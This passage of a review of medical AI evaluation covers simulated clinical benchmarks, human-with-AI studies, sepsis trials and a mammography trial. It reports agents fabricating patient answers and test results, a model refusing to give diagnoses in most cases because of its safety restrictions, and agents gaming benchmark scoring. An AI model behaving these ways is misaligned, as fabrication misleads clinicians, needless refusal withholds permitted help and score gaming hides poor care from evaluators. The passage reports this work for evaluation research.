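A developer would do best to combine these methods, using separate cases for each. The training questions can be public. The cases for choosing between versions should be private and include altered copies, so that the developer doesn't choose a version that relies on shortcuts. A third set should consist of recent cases that the developer uses only once, on the chosen version. This would also settle the conflict in the 2019 proposal between a suite that developers can learn from and one that regulators can trust. But somebody other than the developer would have to hold the third set and pay for a new one each time.

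## Testing systems in simulated clinical work

Most of the benchmarks described so far give a system a complete question and score its answer. Some medical AI systems now work as agents, which gather information and take a series of actions. In an emergency department, an agent might take a history, order a blood test, read the result and decide whether the patient needs a scan. To test agents, researchers put them in a simulated clinic, where they have to request the information they need.

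### What a written case gives away

A system that reads a written case benefits from decisions people have already made. If the case mentions a potassium level, a doctor decided to measure potassium, and a writer decided that the result was worth including.

*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces VivaBench, a benchmark of about 1,000 cases in which the system under test can either read the whole case or request each finding separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first choice of diagnosis was right in 69 percent of cases when it read the whole case and in 35 percent when it had to request findings. The other five models also lost about half or more of their accuracy. Typical failures were sticking to an early idea, stopping too soon, ordering needless tests and overlooking an urgent condition.

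### A simulated encounter step by step

EDBench-CP, which Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, built from 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain, works as follows:

1. The agent receives roughly what a doctor would know when the patient arrives, such as age, sex, main complaint, pain score and a short history.
2. It writes down its interpretation of the evidence, which is free, and then requests one item, such as a physical examination, an electrocardiogram or a blood test.
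3. The program looks up the result in the patient's record, returns it and adds the price to a bill that the agent can see. A blood draw costs $45.
4. If the hospital never did the test, the program replies that no result is available and charges for it anyway.
5. The agent continues until it submits a diagnosis, which it must do by step 20.
6. A model judge compares this diagnosis with the one at discharge and gives it 1 to 5 points. Four points or more count as correct.

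Other simulations include a patient the system can talk to. In *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026), language models play three supporting roles. The patient is given the symptoms and history but not the diagnosis, a measurement agent has the test results, and a moderator has the correct diagnosis. The system under test plays the doctor and starts with a brief instruction, such as to evaluate a patient with chest pain and palpitations. Each question or test request uses one of 20 turns. At the end, the moderator judges whether the doctor's diagnosis is the same disease as the correct one. *Medmarks* includes AgentClinic, with the same turn limit, in its larger suite.

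Every simulation needs a rule for when an agent orders a test that the real patient never had. EDBench-CP's rule avoids made-up results, but it penalizes an agent for ordering a sensible test that the hospital's doctors didn't think of. VivaBench returns a normal value for any standard blood test the case doesn't mention, though the patient's real value may have been abnormal. Other benchmarks have a language model invent a result. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, found that laboratory results invented by general-purpose models kept only 16 to 62 percent of the diagnostic signal in real results, compared with 70 to 84 percent for models trained for the job.

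### AgentClinic's results

Schmidgall and colleagues built cases from MedQA exam questions and from the hospital records in MIMIC-IV, a research database that EDBench-CP also uses. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Doctor | Cases from exam questions | Cases from hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 42.9 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 58.3 | 38.1 |
| Three physicians | 54 | – |
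| GPT-4 | 51.6 | 34.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19 | 8.5 |

These scores look much lower than the 90 percent that language models had reached on US licensing exam questions by late 2023. A model's MedQA score only weakly predicted its score in AgentClinic. But comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of having to ask for information, because AgentClinic also removes the multiple-choice options. VivaBench is better evidence for that effect, since its models never saw a list of options.

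GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the number of turns. It was 25 percent with ten turns, 52 percent with 20 and 43 percent with 30. With 20 turns, GPT-4 obtained 67 percent of the relevant information on average, with 72 percent in the cases it got right and 63 percent in those it got wrong.

The physicians' results are too uncertain to use as a baseline because their average has a margin of 28.5 points either way. Three clinicians also rated the realism of 20 conversations, giving the doctor 6.2 out of 10 and the patient 6.7, but the raters' initials match those of three of the paper's authors.

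### What tools add and what they cost

Schmidgall and colleagues also gave the doctor tools, such as web search, textbooks, and a notebook that carries over from one patient to the next. The notebook nearly doubled Llama 3's accuracy, from about 21 to 41 percent, while GPT-3.5 did worse with every tool. The gain for Claude 3.5 is unclear because its best score with a tool, 56.1 percent, was below the 62.1 percent it scored without tools in the main comparison. The two experiments probably differed in some other way.

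Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, examined the cost more closely. They compared Meta's Llama-4 with OpenManus, an open-source agent system that ran on the same model but could browse the web, run code and edit files. They used AgentClinic and two sets of difficult questions, MedAgentsBench and the biology and medicine part of Humanity's Last Exam. The table has the most accurate version of OpenManus for each test:

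| Test | Llama-4 alone | OpenManus | Tokens used, compared with Llama-4 | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, exam cases | 51.4% | 60.3% | 12 times | 32 → 69 |
| AgentClinic, hospital records | 21.0% | 28.0% | 12 times | 25 → 102 |
| MedAgentsBench | 23.2% | 30.3% | 106 times | 0.08 → 20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text | 5.0% | 8.6% | 14 times | 7 → 11 |

(The paper's text gives Llama-4 24.0 percent on the hospital records, but the published confidence interval fits the 21.0 percent in its table.)

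Only the gain on MedAgentsBench was statistically significant. On the exam cases, OpenManus diagnosed about 19 more of 214 patients correctly, but a real improvement can easily fail to reach significance in a test of that size, so this result doesn't show that tools don't help. In cases with medical images, though, the best version of OpenManus was 2.5 points ahead of Llama-4 when the image was provided at the start and 0.8 points behind when the agent had to request it.

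The original version of OpenManus also fabricated information in 97 percent of the exam cases, assuming an answer the patient hadn't given or a test result it hadn't requested. Liu and colleagues report that safeguards resolved 89.9 percent of these fabrications, but that figure compares the number left in an improved version with the total in the original. The improved version's filter blocked 814 of that version's 986 fabrications, or about 83 percent. The rest still affected about a third of its cases, although accuracy in those cases was not significantly lower.

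A model can score very low in a simulation because it does not give a diagnosis, rather than because its medical reasoning is poor. GPT-4.1 scored 1.4 percent on the exam cases in AgentClinic but 28.8 percent on MedAgentsBench, just behind OpenManus. Liu and colleagues attribute the low AgentClinic score to the model's safety restrictions. It gave no diagnosis in more than 93 percent of the image cases.

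### A correct diagnosis after an incomplete encounter

The models in these two studies are now old. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, tested 31 models, including recent ones, on 333 encounters written by clinicians. An agent has 32 turns to question a simulated patient, use clinical tools and record a diagnosis. To pass, it must get the diagnosis right, take every required action, respect limits on those actions, and ask about every topic the clinician listed. The results are percentages:

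| Model | Correct diagnosis | All required actions | Topics asked about | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7 | 44.1 | 89.9 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7 | 49.8 | 84.4 | 28.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4 | 39.3 | 88.0 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 66.4 | 12.9 | 79.5 | 3.9 |

The best models now diagnose these patients well. The pass rate is low partly because of the all-or-nothing rule. The median case has five required actions, and an agent with an 85 percent chance of completing each one will complete all five only 44 percent of the time. The main results include no clinicians, so nobody knows how often a good doctor would pass, and a doctor might well skip an action that a colleague had put on the list.

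Having to question the patient no longer lowers every model's diagnostic accuracy. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 12.9 percentage points higher in the full encounter than when it worked from a summary of the patient's history, perhaps because it could order tests there. DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy was 34.5 points lower in the encounter than from the summary.

Consistency is another problem, and it matters to a hospital as much as success in a single attempt. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents inside a health record system. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, completing 46.3 percent of tasks in a single attempt, but it succeeded in all three attempts on fewer than a third of the tasks.

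### Three dimensions and a patient with abdominal pain

Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that a benchmark should score the whole course of an encounter on three dimensions:

- **Action appropriateness** is whether the agent chooses sensible actions at the right time.
- **Process safety** is whether it avoids unsafe steps, such as recommending a drug without checking for reasons not to give it.
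- **Resource stewardship** is whether it avoids unnecessary tests, procedures, referrals and costs.

Their paper gives no scoring formula, but an invented example shows how one could work. A 24-year-old woman has pain in the lower right abdomen. System A takes a history that includes drug allergies, examines her, and orders a blood count ($40), a pregnancy test ($10) and an ultrasound ($150). The ultrasound shows an inflamed appendix, and the system refers her to a surgeon. System B does the same but omits the pregnancy test and, after the ultrasound has already answered the question, orders a CT scan ($300). Both diagnose appendicitis. Suppose a panel of experts requires two safety checks, for allergies and for pregnancy:

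| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis | Correct | Correct |
| Sensible actions | 6 of 6 (100%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Required safety checks | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Spending on justified tests | $200 of $200 (100%) | $190 of $490 (39%) |

A benchmark that scores only the diagnosis would rate the systems as equal. System B exposed a woman who might have been pregnant to radiation from a scan she didn't need. If she turns out not to be pregnant, the omission did no harm, but that was luck, and over enough patients the same omission would harm someone.

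System B's average of 57 percent is not very useful. The scan counts against it twice, as a poor action and as wasted money, while skipping the pregnancy test saved $10. An average also allows low cost to make up for poor safety. It would be better to require the safety checks for a pass, as KlinikeBench does with its required actions, and to report the other two scores separately.

EDBench-CP shows why cost and safety need separate scores. Wu and colleagues found that ten open-weight models badly misdiagnosed between 24 and 45 percent of patients with time-critical conditions, such as a heart attack or a torn aorta. Qwen3.8-27B had the best average diagnostic score and the lowest median cost, $105, but it badly misdiagnosed 30.2 percent of these patients. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B cost $374 and badly misdiagnosed 24.5 percent. With 139 such patients in the test, the difference is only about eight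 people and could be chance, but an emergency department would still want to know about it before choosing the cheaper model.

### Examining AI as medical students are examined

Medical schools faced a similar problem with written exams. Many now also use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students take histories, examine patients and deal with unexpected situations while an examiner works through a long checklist. In *Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic*, Mehandru, Miao and colleagues (2024) proposed an equivalent for AI. They took the idea of simulation partly from self-driving cars. Their test would score the intermediate steps as well as the result, and would use a panel of human raters because individual clinicians often disagree.

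*Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing from psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and traits. Evaluators would first identify the underlying abilities a doctor needs and then choose a suitable test for each. To test empathy, for example, they could have a chatbot talk to an actor playing someone who has just received tragic news. In theory, a measure of an underlying ability also predicts performance on tasks that no benchmark covers.

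Sun and colleagues warn that human traits may not map onto AI systems, and this is the main weakness of examining AI like a student. For example, an examiner can assume that a student who takes a good history will stay coherent throughout the encounter, but this assumption can fail for AI. In KlinikeBench, a small model, Qwen3-4B, passed an encounter with a heart patient even though some of its later statements were garbled.

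*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) tests an AI agent in BodyInteract, software that medical students already train on. The virtual patient's condition can worsen while the user or model decides what to do. In a case of low blood sugar, Gemini 2.5 Pro stabilized the patient in all 60 runs and took 177 seconds on average. Students succeeded in 74 of 78 runs and took 285 seconds. An emergency physician took 263 seconds but needed only six steps, compared with about 13 for the AI.

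The case was easy, since giving sugar and calling an ambulance was enough to complete it. The agent also matched or exceeded the students' completion rates on three harder emergency cases, though it talked to patients less than the students or the physician did. The software company supplied the student data without details of anyone's training, so "student" is a loose description of the comparison group.

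### A simulated hospital

In most of these tests, the agent has one patient and unlimited access to scanners. In *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation*, Luo, Kim and colleagues propose simulating the hospital too. A "patient engine" would calculate how each disease progresses and responds to treatment, and a "hospital engine" would track beds, staff and equipment. If an agent scanned everyone with a headache, a patient with a stroke might then have to wait for a scan. The simulator could also test how an agent copes with several emergencies at once or with a system failure.

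The March 2026 paper describes what the simulator "would" do, but NDTV reported in June that researchers had developed it. An earlier environment, *CP-Env* (2025), already takes simulated patients from triage through specialist consultations and tests to team meetings. It scores clinical results, the process and professional ethics.

Old records contain no outcomes for treatments nobody gave, so a patient engine has to calculate them, and its calculations can be wrong. If the engine overestimates a drug's benefit, agents that prescribe the drug will get better scores. The engine's designers would have to check its results against randomized trials, at least for common treatments. Mehandru and colleagues likewise call for randomized trials to measure how well simulations match real clinical settings.

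### Patients who are too helpful

Simulated patients tend to be articulate, honest and even-tempered. The clinicians who rated AgentClinic's conversations found the patient too wordy. When asked about recent infections, a patient played by GPT-4 volunteered two colds and a stomach bug. Safety training makes it harder to simulate patients who behave badly. GPT-4 refused to act out gender bias in 25 of the 215 conversations designed to include it.

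Some simulations deliberately vary the patients. *PatientSim* (2025) changes their personality, command of the language, memory of their medical history and level of confusion. Four clinical experts gave it 3.89 out of 4 for quality. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* takes a similar approach to test a system that recommends antidepressants. Unlike most benchmark makers, the wider project behind this framework had people who have lived with depression among its advisers.

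Another answer is to repeat the test with different models as the patient. On 50 KlinikeBench tasks, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an OpenAI model as the patient, and two Claude models tied for first with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the patient. The rest of the ranking changed little. Chance is a more likely explanation for the change in first place than an advantage for models tested with a patient model from the same developer, because Claude Opus 5 ranked first on the full set of 333 tasks even with the OpenAI patient.

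The case description can also make the diagnosis too easy. Benchmark makers often adapt it from a discharge summary, whose writer already knew the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues gave four models different descriptions of the same patients. The models diagnosed 25.4 percent correctly from information recorded around arrival, 39.7 percent from a typical benchmark summary and 45.3 percent from the history in the discharge summary. Deleting the names of diseases did not reduce the gap. Part of the gap is legitimate, because the arrival records lack the history a doctor would have taken at the bedside. The remedy is to build cases from notes written before anyone knew the diagnosis, where a hospital has kept them.

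### Several acceptable courses of care

Competent doctors would treat the woman with abdominal pain in different ways. Some would start with a CT scan, and others would wait a few hours and examine her again. A benchmark that compares an agent with one doctor's record would mark most of these choices as errors.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues recommend that panels from several disciplines set ranges of acceptable practice, using guidelines, formal consensus methods and, where appropriate, records of actual care. For this patient, a panel might accept an ultrasound, a CT scan or a period of observation as the first step, and any bill between $50 and $400. It could still require a pregnancy test before any CT scan. An agent would get full marks for any approach within these ranges.

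The range is difficult to set because careless agents pass if it is too wide, and agents fail merely for departing from the panel's habits if it is too narrow. A sensible check would be to have practicing doctors work through the same simulated cases. If many good doctors fall outside the range, the panel should widen it.

Preparing simulated cases takes a lot of expert time. If five experts each spend half an hour per case, 300 cases take 750 hours. The experts also have to revise the ranges when guidelines change. KlinikeBench needed more than 35 clinicians. Software can draft cases, but someone has to review them, and only 990 of VivaBench's 1,952 drafts passed review. Replaying hospital records takes much less work per case, which is how EDBench-CP reached 9,302 cases.

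Developers can also reserve experts' time for the most important decisions. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), clinicians validate the correct way to manage each patient, and a program checks the agent's final decision against it. A model judge grades only the diagnosis and treatment. On 200 sampled outputs, its agreement with physicians had a kappa of 0.92 for diagnosis and 0.89 for treatment.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

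An agent can learn to collect points without giving better care. KlinikeBench gives credit for a topic once the agent has asked about it, whether or not the agent uses the answer, so an agent could earn points by reciting a checklist. If the score depends heavily on cost, an agent may learn to order no tests and guess, because that is the easiest way to save money.

There is little evidence on how often this happens in clinical simulations. Fang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B on successful encounters by stronger models, which raised its pass rate from 0 to 8 percent. The rate was 6 percent after further training with a reward for all four criteria, and 10 percent when the reward was for the diagnosis alone. With only 50 test cases, these differences are too small to be meaningful, and they don't show that the model had learned to cheat.

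The best way to keep an agent from exploiting one measure is to add another that penalizes the exploit. NOHARM counts both harmful actions and omissions, and GPAgentBench-2K penalizes both expensive workups and missed referrals. Clinicians should also read a sample of the encounters that passed, because an examiner would have noticed Qwen's garbled sentences at once.

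## Whether benchmark scores carry over to patient care

Language models score much higher on medical exams than on tests that resemble clinical work. The most complete figures come from *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a systematic review from December 2025. The reviewers screened 3,917 records and found 39 medical benchmarks. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84 to 90 percent on exam-style questions and 45 to 69 percent on practice-based tests. The reviewers conclude that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness."

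That is probably true, but the gap doesn't prove it. The two ranges come from different benchmarks with different cases and scoring rules, and the reviewers did not pool them. The lower range combines success rates on a set of diagnostic cases (46 percent) and a benchmark for agents (70 percent) with a share of rubric points on HealthBench (60 percent), and a stricter rubric could widen the gap.

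The reviewers also cite a fairer comparison, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82 percent on written cases to 62.7 percent in conversations. But both figures come from tests, and a practice-based benchmark has no real patients who forget to mention a symptom or doctors who ignore the advice. A model's usefulness also depends on whether doctors catch its mistakes and whether anyone acts on its answers. To measure it, researchers have to include the people who would use the model.

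### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten invented scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

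The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use anything they would use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

When the models received the full scenario and answered on their own, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to roughly 45 percent of cases.

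| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in a participant's answer, on average (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

(The control group's average was between 0.55 and 0.67.)

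Information got lost at two points. First, participants often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant began with an incomplete description, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. This helps explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of conversations. Second, participants had trouble picking out the relevant conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7 percent were relevant, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

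The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The gap between models and people in naming conditions may be somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to be correct, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. This scoring rule doesn't affect the level-of-care results, where the gap was smaller.

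Bean and colleagues also checked whether two tests without human participants would have predicted the result. In the first, they gave the models 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions. The models mostly reached the pass mark of 60 percent, but in several scenarios a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent. In the second test, GPT-4o played the participant in 300 conversations. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, almost twice as often as real users, and chose the right level of care 57.3 percent of the time.

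The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated users did 10 points better at choosing care in one scenario than in another, real users did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real users' scores. These estimates are very imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, so the difference in average scores is stronger evidence. That difference is a serious problem for clinical agent benchmarks that rely on simulated patients.

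The study's participants were not ill or frightened, and its models date from 2024. Newer models may lose less information, since the best ones asked about more topics than GPT-4o did in KlinikeBench. But KlinikeBench's patients were also simulated, so testing this would require repeating the experiment with real people.

### The sepsis trials by the proposers' group

Clinicians know which symptoms matter and can judge an AI's suggestion better than the public can. Several of the researchers behind the 2019 proposal tested how well clinicians use AI advice when diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Establishing Rigorous and Cost-effective Clinical Trials for Artificial Intelligence Models* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), they argue that a trial of medical AI needs control groups for clinicians as well as for patients. This is a considerable change from their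 2019 workflow, which had no trial between the benchmark suite and the regulator.

The study involved 125 clinicians at 14 medical centers in China. Each clinician diagnosed six cases in each of ten settings, for a total of 7,500 diagnoses. In one setting, the clinicians had no AI system. In another, they received advice from a random model without knowing it was random. The other eight settings used four real models, each in a visible and a hidden version. Clinicians knew the model's name and quality in the visible version and saw only its advice in the hidden version.

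The random model works like a placebo in a drug trial. Receiving any advice might make a clinician look at a case more carefully, and comparing a real model with having no AI system would include that improvement in the model's measured effect. If a real model does no better than the random one, the content of its advice probably isn't helping.

The clinicians' AUC was 64.45 percent without AI and 67.82 percent with the random model, a gain of 3.4 points. In the first round of the study, which used three of the real models, the gains ranged from 2.0 to 10.9 points, so at least one real model appeared to help less than random advice did.

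Gao and colleagues suggest that the random model made clinicians more cautious, especially when it disagreed with them. A simpler explanation is chance. Half of the cases were sepsis, so if each diagnosis is a plain yes or no, the AUC equals the share of correct diagnoses. Each setting had 750 diagnoses, so a score of about 65 percent has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 750), or 1.7 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The random model's gain was 3.4 points, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. This rough calculation ignores that the same clinicians worked in every setting, but the random model's benefit is much less certain than the largest gain of 10.9 points.

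The other surprising result was that clinicians did best with a visible medium-quality model. With it, their accuracy was 69 percent, sensitivity 77 percent and specificity 61 percent, compared with 66, 73 and 59 percent with the visible high-quality model. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the interaction with clinicians matters more than the quality of the model, but the 3-point difference in accuracy could also be due to chance.

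The models' labels are also misleading. They are based on AUCs from an earlier test, 0.85 for the medium model and 0.95 for the high-quality one. *AI.vs.Clinician* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the companion paper on the data, reports AUCs of 0.98 and 0.997 for detecting current sepsis in the cases the clinicians actually saw. The experiment therefore compared two models that were both nearly perfect at this task, although one was labelled as worse.

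The clinicians' scores are therefore more interesting than the ranking of the models. The clinicians were wrong in about a third of the cases, even though the advice they had was almost always right. Unless the models' thresholds were badly set, they must have overruled good advice very often. A benchmark of the models alone would have shown excellent performance without revealing the clinicians' errors.

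### How clinical the trials were

Gao and colleagues registered their study as a clinical trial, but no patient received care in it. Clinicians read stored records from the MIMIC research database on a screen. The researchers chose 3,000 cases from 2,800 patients, half with sepsis and half without, which is far from the natural proportion.

They also kept only periods in which a patient had all seven basic measurements, such as temperature and heart rate, and at least four of seven kinds of advanced examination. The 2019 proposal had criticized other developers for this kind of selection. The selection may be one reason the models did even better on these cases than on their earlier test.

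The study's closest measure to a patient outcome was how much earlier clinicians recognized sepsis, which matters because early antibiotics save lives. Clinicians recognized sepsis an average of 0.75 hours earlier with the high-quality model than with no AI, and 0.07 hours later with a model the team added in the second round. But each case was a snapshot from a fixed time before, at or after the start of sepsis, so the measure can only reflect which snapshots clinicians labelled as sepsis, not any earlier use of antibiotics.

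The study is still better evidence about clinical use than a score for the model alone, because licensed clinicians made the decisions. Other researchers can also reanalyze its records, which the benchmarking organization BenchCouncil makes available to those who describe their project and agree to its conditions.

### VC-MedAI and its simulated clinicians

Recruiting 125 clinicians for every new version of a model is impractical, so Gao and colleagues built a simulator, VC-MedAI, from the first 6,000 diagnoses. It is meant to serve the same purpose as animal experiments in drug development. The group had already used this analogy for benchmark suites in 2019.

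The simulator receives eight facts about a clinician, such as age, department and years of work, and nine about the AI model, including its advice and whether the clinician knows how good the model is. It also receives a condensed version of the patient's data. It uses these to predict whether the clinician will diagnose sepsis, how long the decision will take and which test results they will look at. A developer can generate any number of virtual clinicians and have them work with a new model. A full run of 7,500 diagnoses took under five hours.

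The team tested the simulator by comparing its predictions with 1,500 diagnoses that human clinicians made with the new model in the second round. The simulator predicted the clinicians' final diagnoses with an AUC of 0.82, and its average accuracy was within 3 percent of theirs. It also predicted that the new model would delay the recognition of sepsis by 0.08 hours, compared with 0.07 hours in the human trial.

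That test used a new AI model but no new clinicians. Each of the 125 clinicians did six cases in all ten settings, so the simulator had to predict decisions by the same people whose earlier decisions had trained it. Half of the test diagnoses also came from a group of patients the team had used in the first round. The 125 new virtual clinicians that the team generated later don't solve this problem, because there are no human counterparts to compare them with.

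Gao and colleagues have not tested the simulator on a disease other than sepsis either. They offer a general version that leaves out the patient's data, and they write that its results imply similar performance for other diseases, but those results also come from sepsis diagnoses. A surgeon who tends to ignore sepsis warnings might readily accept a warning about a blood clot, and the simulator has no data from which to learn this.

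VC-MedAI's errors are also large compared with the effects it has to measure. The 3 percent difference in overall accuracy is about the size of the random model's apparent benefit. Within subgroups, the average difference was 7.4 percent for the final diagnosis. VC-MedAI might usefully show before a trial that clinicians will hardly use a new sepsis model, but it is too imprecise to choose between two models of similar value.

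A convincing test would be to build the simulator without data from several hospitals, then use it to predict how clinicians there behave. The existing records may be enough for this if BenchCouncil can provide the hospital groupings it removed to protect clinicians' identities.

### Doctors who improved on bad advice

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite situation, in which the AI system was worse than the doctors. Their system recommends how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It finds the 100 cases in its data most similar to the patient's and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

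The team first tested the system on the records of 6,928 patients, using a statistical method that gives more weight to periods when the doctor's treatment matched the system's recommendation. By this estimate, following the system would have led to better results overall than the doctors' decisions. But the system did significantly worse for patients with abnormal values in many organ systems and for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. In these two kinds of complex case, its estimated results were slightly below the doctors'.

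The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians between four and six complex cases each. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the panel's highest rating. Every physician had one case without advice. For the others, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of advice:

| Advice | Physicians' decisions that were optimal | If they had always followed the advice |
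|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. They seldom accepted it outright. When it was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as giving the suggested amount of fluid but changing the vasopressors. These adjusted plans were usually better than plans unrelated to the advice. Several physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and one felt "like someone else was watching over me."

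The study doesn't show that the system helped, because none of the three kinds of advice led to significantly different results from no advice. The single recommendation came close to a significant difference (p = 0.077), and it led to significantly better decisions than advice on which options to avoid. The researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to protect doctors from the system's mistakes, but it did not.

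The team chose only six cases, all for their difficulty, and used experts' ratings in place of patient outcomes. Even so, both results of the retrospective test would have misled a hospital. The overall result suggested that the system should improve doctors' decisions, while the results for complex cases suggested that it would make them worse. When physicians used the system on complex cases, there was no detectable difference from their unaided decisions.

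### Testing clinicians and AI together

In these three experiments, the AI system's own score did not reliably predict how well people did with it. Members of the public and Chinese clinicians did much worse than the good models they used, while American specialists did better than the poor model they used. In *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude from similar concerns that evaluators should test the clinician and the AI system together. They suggest using simulated reading rooms, measuring how long the work takes, and running trials that compare reading the AI's result first with reading the image first.

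Testing radiologists and an AI system together can reveal problems that don't appear when each is tested alone. An accurate system can slow radiologists down if its results are tedious to check, and a system that is confident when it is wrong can persuade them to accept a mistake. For this second reason, Lin and colleagues also want benchmarks to check calibration. When a well-calibrated system gives findings an 80 percent probability, about 80 percent of them turn out to be real.

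Lin and colleagues suggest asking whether a human and an AI together do better than both the human alone and the AI alone. That standard is too strict for a hospital deciding whether to buy a system, for which the better comparison is with current practice. Suppose doctors alone are right in 70 percent of cases, the AI in 90 percent, and doctors with the AI in 80 percent. The combination fails the standard, but patients would be better off than they are now. A combination that matched the doctors' accuracy in half the time would also fail. The AI's score alone is still useful because it shows how much of the system's ability is lost when doctors use it.

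There are good objections to testing only the combination of clinician and model. The result depends on the particular clinicians, their training and the design of the screen, so a score from one hospital may not apply to the next. If a combination does badly, developers can't tell whether to improve the model or the way it presents its advice unless they also test the model alone. Bean and colleagues could locate the failure because they measured each stage separately. Some systems also make decisions without a clinician. The eye-screening system in Western Australia told most patients that they needed no referral, so its own errors matter directly.

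A benchmark suite could include tests with clinicians and still keep its cases and scoring rule fixed. It would need instructions for recruiting the clinicians, a comparison group that works without AI and, following Gao and colleagues, another that receives random advice. Developers could then run all the automatic tests on every version and the test with clinicians only on the few they might release.

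### Trials that follow patients

Even a well-designed test with clinicians and stored cases ends with a decision, so it doesn't show what happens to the patient afterwards. The Swedish mammography trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) followed women after the decision. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious findings.

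The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the mammogram, so a tumor that both the AI system and the radiologist overlook still counts as a miss if it then causes a lump.

The trial found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the AI procedure as no worse if the upper end of this interval was at most 20 percent above equality, and 1.18 is just within that limit. The trial therefore shows that the AI procedure meets this standard, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

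Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Earlier results from the trial, which AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarizes, had shown 44 percent less reading work for radiologists and 29 percent more cancers found at screening. (The headline is wrong about interval cancers, which were slightly rarer with AI.)

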